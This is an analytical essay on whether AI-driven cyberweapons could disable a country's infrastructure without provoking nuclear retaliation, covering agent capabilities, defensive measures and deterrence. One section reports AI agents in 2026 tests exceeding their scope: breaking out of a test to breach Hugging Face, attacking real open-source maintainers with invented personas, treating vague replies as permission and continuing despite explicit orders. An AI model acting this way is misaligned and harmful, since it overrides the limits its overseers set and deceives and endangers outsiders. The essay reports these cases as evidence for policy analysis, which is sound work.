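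Dubber and Lazar answer three objections, one of which is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work in messy, hostile conditions. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield because data travels in standard, labeled formats. They add that NotPetya and WannaCry, another program that spread worldwide in 2017, together caused more than $14 billion in damage even though neither could adapt. This is a good reply to doubts about whether an agent could cause harm, but it doesn't show that the harm would stay in one country. An agent robust enough to spread but still prone to misidentifying its targets would be the worst kind to release.

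Another objection is that defenders would notice an agent copying itself because AI models are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each. In four known data thefts, however, hackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection. An agent could also install the full model only on powerful, neglected computers and put small programs elsewhere. But unlike a data thief, the agent has to keep running after the data is moved. Running a model that large requires expensive chips, whose owners may notice that somebody else is using them.

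Skeptics of a ban on agents that copy themselves argue that cyberweapons are cheap and their use is easy to deny, and that inspectors could not verify a ban without exposing the secret flaws that make the weapons work. Code can also leak, as it did when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, which other attackers quickly adopted. These are strong reasons to doubt that a ban would hold, but it might still discourage some states from deploying such agents.

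### How much of the argument has come true

The evidence on the weakest link is much better now than when Dubber and Lazar wrote. In December 2026, AISI disclosed that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the research section of a well-protected simulated company network. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI gave the models only an objective and had not planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

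This is fairly direct evidence that an AI can plan and carry out a long intrusion without human direction. But the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The objective was also narrow, because the models had to work out how to take over a set of computers but did not have to judge which computers in a country to leave alone.

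There is much less evidence for self-copying weapons. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy in December 2025, but only in tightly controlled experiments. In July 2026, one agent in an AISI test left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. This is a form of coordination, but it is far easier than moving a large AI model to other people's computers and keeping it running there. The hidden, self-repairing network is still an extrapolation, and so is the prediction that states will deploy agents before they are ready, which depends on decisions that governments have not publicly made.

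### AI agents that exceeded their scope

In several cases in 2026, AI agents attacked systems that their testers had not meant them to attack. The largest case was in July, when agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

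Later that month, AISI found that agents in its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

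AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off some safety filters and not told them to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison therefore found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". This setup let the agents reach real people, but their tactics still matter because nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible within the rules, yet agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

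Other agents attacked the wrong target because they were mistaken about where they were. In a test by Irregular, a fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a configuration error had connected the test to the internet. An OpenAI model attacked the real site, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August. Anthropic describes four incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was online. Anthropic searched past transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no other cases as serious, so such incidents seem to be rare.

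AISI then measured the behaviour in a simulation that gave models difficult hacking tasks after earlier attempts had failed, with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

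Clearer instructions made attacks much less frequent. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios that most often led to trouble and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs with attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Before the line was added, Astra had asked for permission in 82% of runs of these scenarios. An automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

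OpenAI, however, says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra may well behave better on ordinary work and worse when a hard hacking task leaves it no obvious way forward, which is the more relevant case for a cyberweapon.

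Even a small failure rate could ruin a large attack. If each of 1,000 agents had a 0.1% chance of attacking something off limits, and the chances were independent, at least one would do so about 63% of the time. Most such mistakes would probably be minor, but one involving a nuclear early-warning system could be disastrous.

The evidence on whether people can stop misbehaving agents is also mixed. In its July incident, AISI noticed the misbehaviour on the 28th, three days after it began, and contained it within about an hour. AISI could shut the agents down because they were running on its own machines.

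A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the attack on the software project in a simulation. The researchers edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with 16 such edits. When they also added an explicit order not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. They put this order in the summary, but an operator would normally put it in the main instructions, so the experiment may understate how well the model obeys. Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated.

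### Why a military system might behave differently

All these agents were general-purpose commercial models in unusual conditions. A military could train its model to respect a list of targets, block its connections to everything else, keep a person available to answer its questions, and test the system for years before using it. On that view, the 2026 incidents exaggerate the danger. The single line that cut Astra's attacks from 26 to 4 suggests that vague instructions caused some of the misbehaviour, and a careful military would fix those.

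Other differences make a military system more dangerous. Its makers would remove the safeguards that stop commercial models from attacking people, and they might train it to deceive defenders and persist when blocked. It would operate on real networks full of outsiders, sometimes out of contact with its commanders. Souly and colleagues think Astra may have broken the rules partly because it recognised the simulation, in which case its behaviour there is weaker evidence of how a model would act in a real operation. But a model that often mistakes real people for simulated ones could make the same error in a war.

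The agents left their targets because attacking an outsider looked like a way to complete a hard task. The same reason would apply to a weapon. An agent ordered to disable a country's power companies might find that the easiest route was through a supplier that also served the attacker's allies. A commander could forbid that route, but the attack would then lose one of the best ways to reach many operators at once.

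A state could also use AI to build the weapon without letting AI run it. Agents would help study the targets and write the payloads, and people would check each payload and decide in advance what it could do. Such a weapon would be closer to Stuxnet than to the agents that Dubber and Lazar fear, and probably much easier to keep on target. But checking payloads for thousands of sites would bring back part of the labour shortage that AI was supposed to solve.

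## What defenders can do, and how fast

The fifth premise is that defences do not close the gap in time. After breaking in, an attacker has to get past six kinds of defence before causing lasting damage. They are listed here in the order the attacker would meet them.

| Defence | What the attacker loses | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Removing flaws | A way in that still works on the day | Testing each fix, and stopping the plant to install it |
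| Separating control networks from the internet | A route from outside to the machines | Engineers must travel to jobs they now do remotely |
| Finding intruders | Years of undisturbed access | Sensors, and skilled staff to investigate alerts |
| Physical protections that software can't override | Commands that break equipment | Fitting and testing devices at every site |
| Manual operation | The victim's dependence on computers | Trained people close to every site |
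| Spares and clean backups | A long outage | Expensive equipment that may sit unused for years |

Patching, separation and monitoring keep attackers away from the controls. Safety devices, manual operation and spares limit the damage if attackers get there anyway.

### Finding flaws before the attacker does

Defenders can find flaws with the same AI that attackers use. In a British government trial, teams used frontier models to search the government's public code and found 407 security problems. Some could have let an attacker bypass a login or run commands on a government computer. Departments fixed all the critical ones, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. People still had to check the findings and decide which to fix first.

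That checking can cost far more than the AI. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise on a copy of the institute's research platform. For less than £150, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. But when models only read the source code, they reported many problems that turned out to be exaggerated or harmless, and AISI needed its most experienced engineers to tell which ones mattered.

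The largest programme of this kind is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American participants, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not use the model. The participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

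Mosk also found that the share of participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody attacked. Mosk thinks defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did, which is plausible, but the figures are better evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm than that attackers had fewer flaws to use.

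The study is also limited as evidence about infrastructure because none of its 13 participants mainly makes industrial controllers, and Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes.

Restricted access also protects some countries better than others. Chinese firms that buy American software get the fixes, but Chinese firms can't use Mythos on their own code. Independent researchers made up for a little of this. Those who had worked only on participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. The premise is therefore more plausible if the attacker has a large lead in AI and refuses to share it, the situation Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind.

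### When more searching helps the attacker

If both sides get better at finding flaws, it is not obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study this with a simple model. A system contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is:

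A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders are both looking for them. If each side finds 10, they will rarely find the same ones, and attackers can expect nine they can use. If each finds 50, attackers can expect 25. If each finds 90, attackers are back to nine, because defenders have found nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps that an attacker can break through and very large ones can cover the whole border.

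The model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. Of its assumptions, this is the most likely to fail in a power station or water plant. The last column of the next table shows how the result changes if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
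| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When half the fixes are missing, the number of usable flaws keeps rising and defenders never gain the advantage. A country may therefore benefit very little from giving its infrastructure companies excellent AI for finding flaws but no way to fix them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searches for software flaws have an ambiguous effect in the short term. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to benefit if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

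*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) shows that faster patching might not be enough either. It models discovery and patching as separate steps, and the slower one limits the defence. At the starting rates in its example, patching is slower, but defenders still contain the problem, with an expected total of 34 exploits. When both sides double their abilities, patching becomes fast enough, but discovery can't keep up with the attackers and the expected number of exploits grows without limit. This result depends on the example's rates, so it shows only that equal progress can favour the attacker.

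*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that in contests between AI agents, there was no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of breaking in when defenders had to keep their services running. The researchers were testing their own tool, and the contests left out the long patching delays that real operators face.

### 179 days of exposure

A patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. Suppose they can turn a patch into a working attack in one day, but a plant takes 180 days to install the patch. The plant is then exposed for 179 days. If AI finds the flaw a year sooner, the exposure starts a year sooner but lasts just as long. Earlier discovery helps if an attacker already knew about the flaw, but the plant is still safe only after it installs the patch.

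Finding more flaws can make the plant's position worse. With two such patches a year, the plant has about one known but unfixed flaw at any given time, and with four it has about two. If it installed each of the four within 30 days, the average would fall to about 0.3.

Installation times also determine how long attackers have to hit a whole country. Suppose 100 operators use the same controller and install a patch at a steady rate over 360 days, so that the average wait is 180 days. Attackers who need at least 80 unpatched operators must strike within 72 days. If all the operators finish within 60 days, the attackers have only 12. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 spent much longer than 72 days learning to use the controls. A human team that started work when the patch came out would probably be too late, but a team that already had hidden access and knew the plants might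 not be. AI could also make learning the controls much faster.

Patching in OT is likely to be slow for several reasons. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) used AI to find flaws in real industrial equipment and reports that the manufacturers did not respond in good time. Operators can't install a patch until the manufacturer releases one. Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate, warns that much of today's technology is outdated or unsupported, or belongs to organisations without enough staff to install patches, according to SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*.

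*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes such organisations as facing stronger attackers without being able to make use of AI defences. The small water companies in Minnesota are probably typical. A better model would not help them much if they had nobody to act on its findings.

### Outages from rushed updates

Operators could install patches sooner, but rushing can also cause outages. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the NSA all had computer failures within about a week. Officials and security experts suspected the cause was a rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

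Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Engineers sometimes install emergency patches in core systems within hours, without the usual testing. US secretary of state Marco Rubio said companies' patching was at times causing "short-term disruption".

The evidence about the individual failures is much weaker. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that officials had publicly tied only the failure in an internal NSA communications system to patching a flaw that researchers found with heavy help from AI. Microsoft said its outage, which lasted more than 24 hours, was caused by a network capacity upgrade and had nothing to do with AI. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.

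The FAA failure was the most serious for infrastructure. On 13 November the agency stopped air traffic across the United States for nearly five hours, disrupting more than 20,000 flights, according to The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026). A contractor had been replacing old network equipment. Investigators traced the failure to an overlooked setting on a new router at a remote site in Arkansas, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026). The FAA had also removed a layer of review that assessed the risks of such work.

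This was an equipment upgrade, not an AI-driven patch, but it shows why plant managers are cautious. One badly tested change to an old system can stop a national service without any attacker. A manager who delays a patch for six months may be avoiding an outage that is more likely than a cyberattack. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 caused an estimated $5.4 billion in damage. Dark Reading's *Can Automatic Updates for Critical Infrastructure Be Trusted?* argues for letting customers control updates and install them in stages. Staged installation limits the damage from a bad patch but leaves the sites updated last exposed for longer.

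Operators could also patch only the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Researchers and companies had disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026 by the time of the outages, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Concentrating on those is sensible protection against criminals, but much less useful against a state that is saving its attacks for a war, since the flaws it plans to use may not be on anyone's list.

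### Keeping intruders away from the controls

A plant can keep using an unpatched controller if attackers have no way to reach it. Operators can disconnect the control network from the internet, or put a barrier between it and the office network. The strictest barrier is a data diode, hardware that lets information travel in only one direction. A power station can use one to send readings to head office without letting commands in. American nuclear power stations use data diodes, but many other operators want remote access because it lets a few engineers look after dozens of sites.

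Many industrial controllers are still connected to the open internet, as the attacks on exposed American devices since March 2026 show. Disconnecting them is probably the cheapest improvement a small operator can make, but it would not stop a determined state. Stuxnet reached a plant with no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. Doing this at thousands of plants, however, would take a huge amount of human work.

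Monitoring is meant to catch the attackers who get through. In AISI's exercise on its own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the AI agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. This was a cloud network, and a control network should be easier to monitor because its machines send much the same messages every day. But the operator needs to have sensors installed there and someone available to respond at any hour. Even a small improvement in monitoring would hurt a nationwide campaign, since discovering one intrusion can lead defenders to many others.

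### Slayton on the cost of breaking machines

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that whether a cyber operation favours the attacker or the defender depends on how complicated each side's goal is and how well its organisation manages complicated technology. She compares what each side gains from a particular operation with what it has to spend. Many policymakers believe that cyberspace favours the attacker, but she argues that this claim makes no sense for cyberspace as a whole.

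Slayton attributes most failures of cyber defence to bad management. A well-run defender has complete access to its own systems and can check its software for common errors, keep it up to date and look for intruders. Attackers often seem to have the advantage because their job is simpler. A thief needs only one way into a company's files, while the company has to protect every computer.

Attackers lose much of their advantage when they want to damage physical machinery, because they have to understand the physical process as well as the computers. Engineers pass on much of that knowledge without writing it down, so an attacker may need spies to get it. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet cost the United States and Israel hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. She stresses in her *Author's Response to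 Article Review 83* (2017) that these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Her argument counts strongly against the superweapon, since wrecking most of a country's infrastructure is about as complicated a goal as an attacker could choose. But she also found that most of the costs on both sides came from skilled labour rather than technology. AI could greatly reduce the attacker's costs if it can replace the hackers and engineers. It would help less with facts that only the people who run the plant know.

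Cost estimates are also of limited use. Slayton notes that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to care much about the cost of Stuxnet. A government that expected to subdue a nuclear rival might spend far more. Cost would then matter only if even a very rich state couldn't pay it, or if money couldn't buy the missing knowledge in time.

Robert Lee of Dragos thinks this difficulty has made defenders complacent. He told the Financial Times, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, that OT often has weak protection precisely because attacking it used to be so hard. AI models can now analyze equipment manuals and past accidents. If he is right, some plants that relied on this difficulty instead of security measures will become easier to attack.

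### Safety devices and manual operation

Some protections work even if the attacker controls every computer in the plant. A relief valve opens when pressure pushes hard enough against a spring, whatever the control room's screens show. A mechanical trip can stop a turbine that spins too fast. With these devices in place, an attack that would have destroyed a machine may only stop it.

Old plants often have mechanical protections because their engineers worried about accidents. But these devices guard against particular dangers, and an attacker may find a harmful combination of commands that nobody anticipated. Operators have also replaced some of them with digital safety systems, which are more flexible but contain software. A protection that software can override is much less useful against this kind of attack. In 2017 hackers got into a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, the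 computers that shut the plant down before an accident. The hackers made a mistake that caused the controllers to stop the plant, and engineers then discovered the intrusion.

Fitting independent devices everywhere would be expensive, but a country could start with the big generators and transformers that might take years to replace. An attacker who can't ruin those has to keep undamaged equipment switched off, which is much harder to sustain for months.

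If equipment is undamaged, operators can return it to service sooner by running it manually, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, switched some of its plants to manual operation after criminals locked its computers in March 2019. It kept much of its production going, but the attack cost tens of millions of dollars.

Companies that have automated heavily may find it difficult to run their equipment by hand. A utility that controls 200 substations from one room probably does not have 200 crews, and younger staff may never have done so. Some processes also change too quickly for people to control safely. Regular practice would help, but it takes working time and can interrupt production. Many companies could reasonably aim to keep a reduced service going, such as water at low pressure or power for a few hours a day.

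### Clean backups and spare parts

Backups are useful only if the attacker can't reach them. When the NotPetya malware wiped Maersk's network in 2017, it destroyed nearly every copy of the records that controlled who could log in. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived. The company's ten-day recovery depended partly on that copy. A company can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a copy offline, which is cheap compared with most other defences.

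A backup must also be clean. If an intruder has been inside a network for five years, last month's backup may contain the intruder's hidden programs. Engineers might have to reinstall all the software from the manufacturers' original copies, then re-enter thousands of settings specific to the plant. They can do this much faster if they have saved those settings separately and practised the procedure.

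Spare parts matter most when an attack breaks equipment. A utility can stock cheap parts, such as the control units that attackers ruined in Poland, but it can't keep a spare for every large transformer. Utilities can share expensive spares, but a nationwide attack would soon use them up. The attackers would also try to infect the replacements, so operators have to remove the attackers from the network before connecting anything new.

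### How ready the United States is

CSIS thinks the United States could survive a large AI-enabled cyberattack, but only if its government and companies coordinate much better than they do now. The cybersecurity agency CISA is supposed to coordinate the civilian response, but it has no clear authority to direct other parts of government. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and usually have no duty to cooperate. Threat information does not always reach small companies, and some programmes that share it have lost funding and now charge for membership.

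CSIS recommends a physical operations centre where officials could work together if the attack disrupted their communications. This is sensible, since a plan that relies on video calls may fail during a blackout. But the assessment is mostly about coordination and does not estimate how long power stations or water companies would need to restore service, which would determine whether the attack had lasting effects.

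Mother Jones reports that CISA has also lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and that the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million. Coordination will be difficult to improve if the agency responsible for it keeps losing experienced staff.

The US Energy Department is doing more practical work through Project Armor, a five-year programme to assess important energy sites and upgrade their cyber and physical security (MeriTalk, 2026). Physical improvements are a good investment because they can remain useful when the attacker's software changes. But AI developers will probably release several new generations of models before the programme ends, so it matters a lot which sites the department protects first.

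Lee thinks defenders could win but doesn't expect them to, because he doubts that countries will do the work. His company sells industrial security, so he has an interest in persuading operators to spend more, but the slow patching and exposed controllers give his view some support.

### Stopping the attack or recovering from it

Defenders don't have to stop every intrusion to defeat the weapon. They have to prevent enough lasting damage that the country can keep going.

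Even a modest chance of recovery can greatly reduce the attackers' chance of success. In the earlier example, attackers need to disable at least 80 of 100 independent operators. If each attack has a 90% chance of working, they almost certainly succeed. But if each disabled operator has a 30% chance of restoring service before stored supplies run out, each attack has only a 63% chance of causing a lasting outage, and the chance of at least 80 lasting outages falls below 0.1%.

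The real improvement would be smaller, because services depend on each other to recover. A water company with perfect backups still can't run its pumps if the power is off and its generator has no diesel. A country should therefore prioritize the services that others need in order to recover, especially the power stations that can restart the grid, the communications their engineers use and the fuel supplies for emergency generators. If those fail, good preparations at many other companies may not help for weeks.

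Recovery also requires less knowledge of the attack than prevention does. A team that has practised rebuilding a control room can use the same skills after a storm, a software fault or an intrusion nobody foresaw. AI could help the team find the cause and write a repair plan. But attackers can interfere with the recovery too.

Defenders can rely least on recovery where an attack could break equipment that takes years to replace, so prevention there has to work the first time. For most other equipment, a defender can tolerate some successful attacks if it can restore service quickly. The fifth premise is therefore doubtful if the target country has protected its largest machines and practised restarting everything else. It is much more plausible if the country has spent its money on finding flaws but has not installed the patches.

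## Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

The sixth premise is that the victim keeps its nuclear forces but does not use them. Suppose the attack has left most of the country without power, running water or phone service, and repairs will take months. The government might not retaliate with nuclear weapons because it can't or because it chooses not to. Only the second explanation fits the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy*, since a weapon that removed the ability to retaliate would fall under strategic monopoly. But the government's ability to retaliate also affects its choice, because a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them quickly.

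### Weapons designed to outlast the country

Nuclear planners have long designed their forces to work even after an attack has destroyed cities, power stations and telephone exchanges. For most of the equipment, a grid failure is less demanding than such an attack.

Missile submarines are the best protected. A nuclear-powered submarine makes its own electricity, oxygen and fresh water, so it can stay submerged until food runs short, usually after two or three months. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that only the people aboard a patrolling American missile submarine know where it is. An intruder who read every file at naval headquarters still could not find it.

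Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which crews can drive out of their bases and hide. The trucks need diesel but not the grid. Missiles in silos can't be hidden, but the silos have backup generators and batteries. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that silo-based missiles react faster than other launchers and that their communications are the hardest to disrupt.

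The crews still need an order, and nuclear states have several ways to send one without the public telephone network. The United States keeps aircraft that can launch missiles from silos remotely and radio submerged submarines through a wire several kilometres long. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down to lower levels if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

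Even an attack directly on these systems would probably only delay retaliation. Acton considers a cyber "kill switch" for a nuclear arsenal fanciful, because the victim could eventually find a way to fire its weapons without the damaged electronics. He thinks an attacker could get at most a "pause button", which would work better against some of the victim's weapons than others. Jon Lindsay, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), says the difficulty of remotely accessing nuclear command and control, and covertly taking it over, "cannot be overstated".

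### Where the protection is thinner

Some arsenals are much less robust than others. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, explains why using percolation theory, which describes how many points and links a network can lose before it falls apart. A network with many routes loses capacity gradually, while one that depends on a few hubs can fail all at once. Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear deterrent, and in an interview on Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider warns that a state in this position has fewer routes to retaliation than it may realise.

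Suppose a state has five independent ways to send a launch order, and an attack has a 50% chance of disabling each. The chance that at least one still works is about 97%. If all five pass through a single data centre that the attack has a 50% chance of disabling, that chance falls to 50%. States have a reason to accept some of this risk, because a central system makes it easier to prevent unauthorised launch orders.

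The ability to retaliate would also decline if the collapse lasted for months. Submarines have to return to a port with working cranes, spare parts and food. Missile crews and mechanics would have families in cities without water. A government could probably count on most of its nuclear forces for the first few weeks, but it might not expect to have them all after a year. If so, it would have to decide whether to retaliate soon after the attack, while its leaders were still in shock.

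AI could make this worse for the victim. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s a state with a large lead in AI could cheaply build radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, along with tens of thousands of space-based interceptors to shoot down the remaining missiles. He argues that missile defence is a bad investment if it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but a good one if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. The Modern War Institute is more doubtful, because AI would also help the side hiding its submarines, for example by running underwater decoys that imitate them.

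These methods belong to strategic monopoly, but they still affect the subnuclear claim. A state with enough AI to wreck a rival's infrastructure might also have made progress in finding its submarines. The victim could not rule this out, and might fear that the blackout was the start of a larger attack.

### Entanglement

An attacker that intends to leave nuclear forces alone may still appear to be attacking them. The underlying problem is entanglement, meaning that nuclear and non-nuclear forces share systems or can threaten each other's. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) argues that this raises the risk of a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

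Early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but can also detect conventional ones, so an enemy fighting a conventional war has a good reason to disable them. The victim would see an attack meant to help win a conventional battle as the loss of part of its nuclear warning system.

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) argues that the risk is growing. Non-nuclear weapons have become better at reaching command systems. The United States relies more on shared systems than it used to, and Russia and China probably do too. American cost-cutting since the Cold War has also left fewer backups. All three countries plan to attack an enemy's command systems in a conventional war.

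Acton writes about military systems, but his argument extends fairly easily to an attack on civilian infrastructure, because military bases generally buy electricity from the civilian grid and use commercial communications for some of their work. During a national blackout, a warning radar might switch to its generator, a satellite ground station might lose a data link, and a missile base might have trouble reaching its off-duty staff. These problems would not stop retaliation, but officers looking for signs of a nuclear attack would see several of their systems failing at once.

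Acton describes two ways that such a misunderstanding could lead to nuclear use:

- A government that fears losing its arsenal may use some of it first, most likely in a limited strike meant to frighten the enemy into backing down. China, Russia, Pakistan and probably North Korea already have acute fears of this kind.
- A government confident in its arsenal may still think that the enemy is blinding its warning system before a nuclear attack. Acton thinks this is the greater danger for the United States.

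Cyberattacks add ways for deterrence to fail. A victim may mistake spying for an attack. Software aimed at an ordinary military network may spread to a nuclear one. The victim may blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, American officials found intruders in military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers in the United States, Canada and Israel.

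A sophisticated attack may also leave no trace, so finding nothing wrong would not fully reassure the government. In the extreme case, it would not learn that an attacker had disabled its missiles until it tried to launch them. If software had just destroyed its power grid, the government would find this possibility easy to believe.

The attacker might telephone the victim's leaders and promise that it had not touched their nuclear forces and did not intend to. But the call would have to get through, and the leaders would have to trust a government that had just wrecked their country's infrastructure.

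Acton thinks that simply making officials aware of entanglement could make escalation less likely, since they would then consider innocent explanations for a lost satellite. In *Entanglement*, the Russian experts Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov argue that the danger is underestimated, even in Russia, because of a deep-rooted belief that any escalation would be deliberate. They also think that Russia's strategic command system is probably safe from cyberattack because it is isolated and well protected, although its radio links to warning satellites are more vulnerable. If they are right on both points, deterrence is more likely to fail because leaders misjudge what is happening than because a cyberattack disables the command system.

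### What five governments say they would do

A government that understands the attack perfectly can still choose to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, contained the clearest public threat to answer an infrastructure attack with nuclear weapons. Kashin, in *Cyberweapons* (2019), is among those who read it as covering cyberattacks.

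The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". A leaked draft, quoted in ITPro's *Will Trump go nuclear over cyber warfare?*, counted among these attacks on civilian "population or infrastructure" and on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems, and the published review kept this language. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns against assuming that cyber operations in such a crisis would stay limited. The review's wording gives one reason they might not, since a cyberattack on infrastructure could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

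The Biden administration's 2022 review omitted the list. It said the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but that they also deterred a narrow range of other attacks with very serious consequences. An attack that ruined most of the country's infrastructure would surely be a candidate.

Russia's nuclear policy, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allows the use of nuclear weapons in two relevant cases. One is an enemy action against critical state or military facilities whose failure would disrupt a nuclear response. The other is conventional aggression that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territory. The first case covers any civilian power station or data line that the nuclear forces turn out to need, which makes entanglement part of official policy. It is less clear whether an attack made only with software counts as conventional aggression.

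China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances, and it repeated this in a government paper on arms control in November 2025. If the promise has no exceptions, China is the safest nuclear-armed country to attack in this way, but the US Defense Department doubts that it has none. The department's 2024 report on China's military said that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or came close to the strategic effects of a nuclear strike. This is an American guess about Chinese thinking, but the second condition closely matches the weapon that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

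Britain says it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence and is deliberately vague about the details. In 2021 it promised not to use them against non-nuclear states that keep their treaty obligations, but reserved the right to reconsider if new technologies could have an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons. France says its weapons protect its vital interests, which it does not define exactly, against attack by any state in any form.

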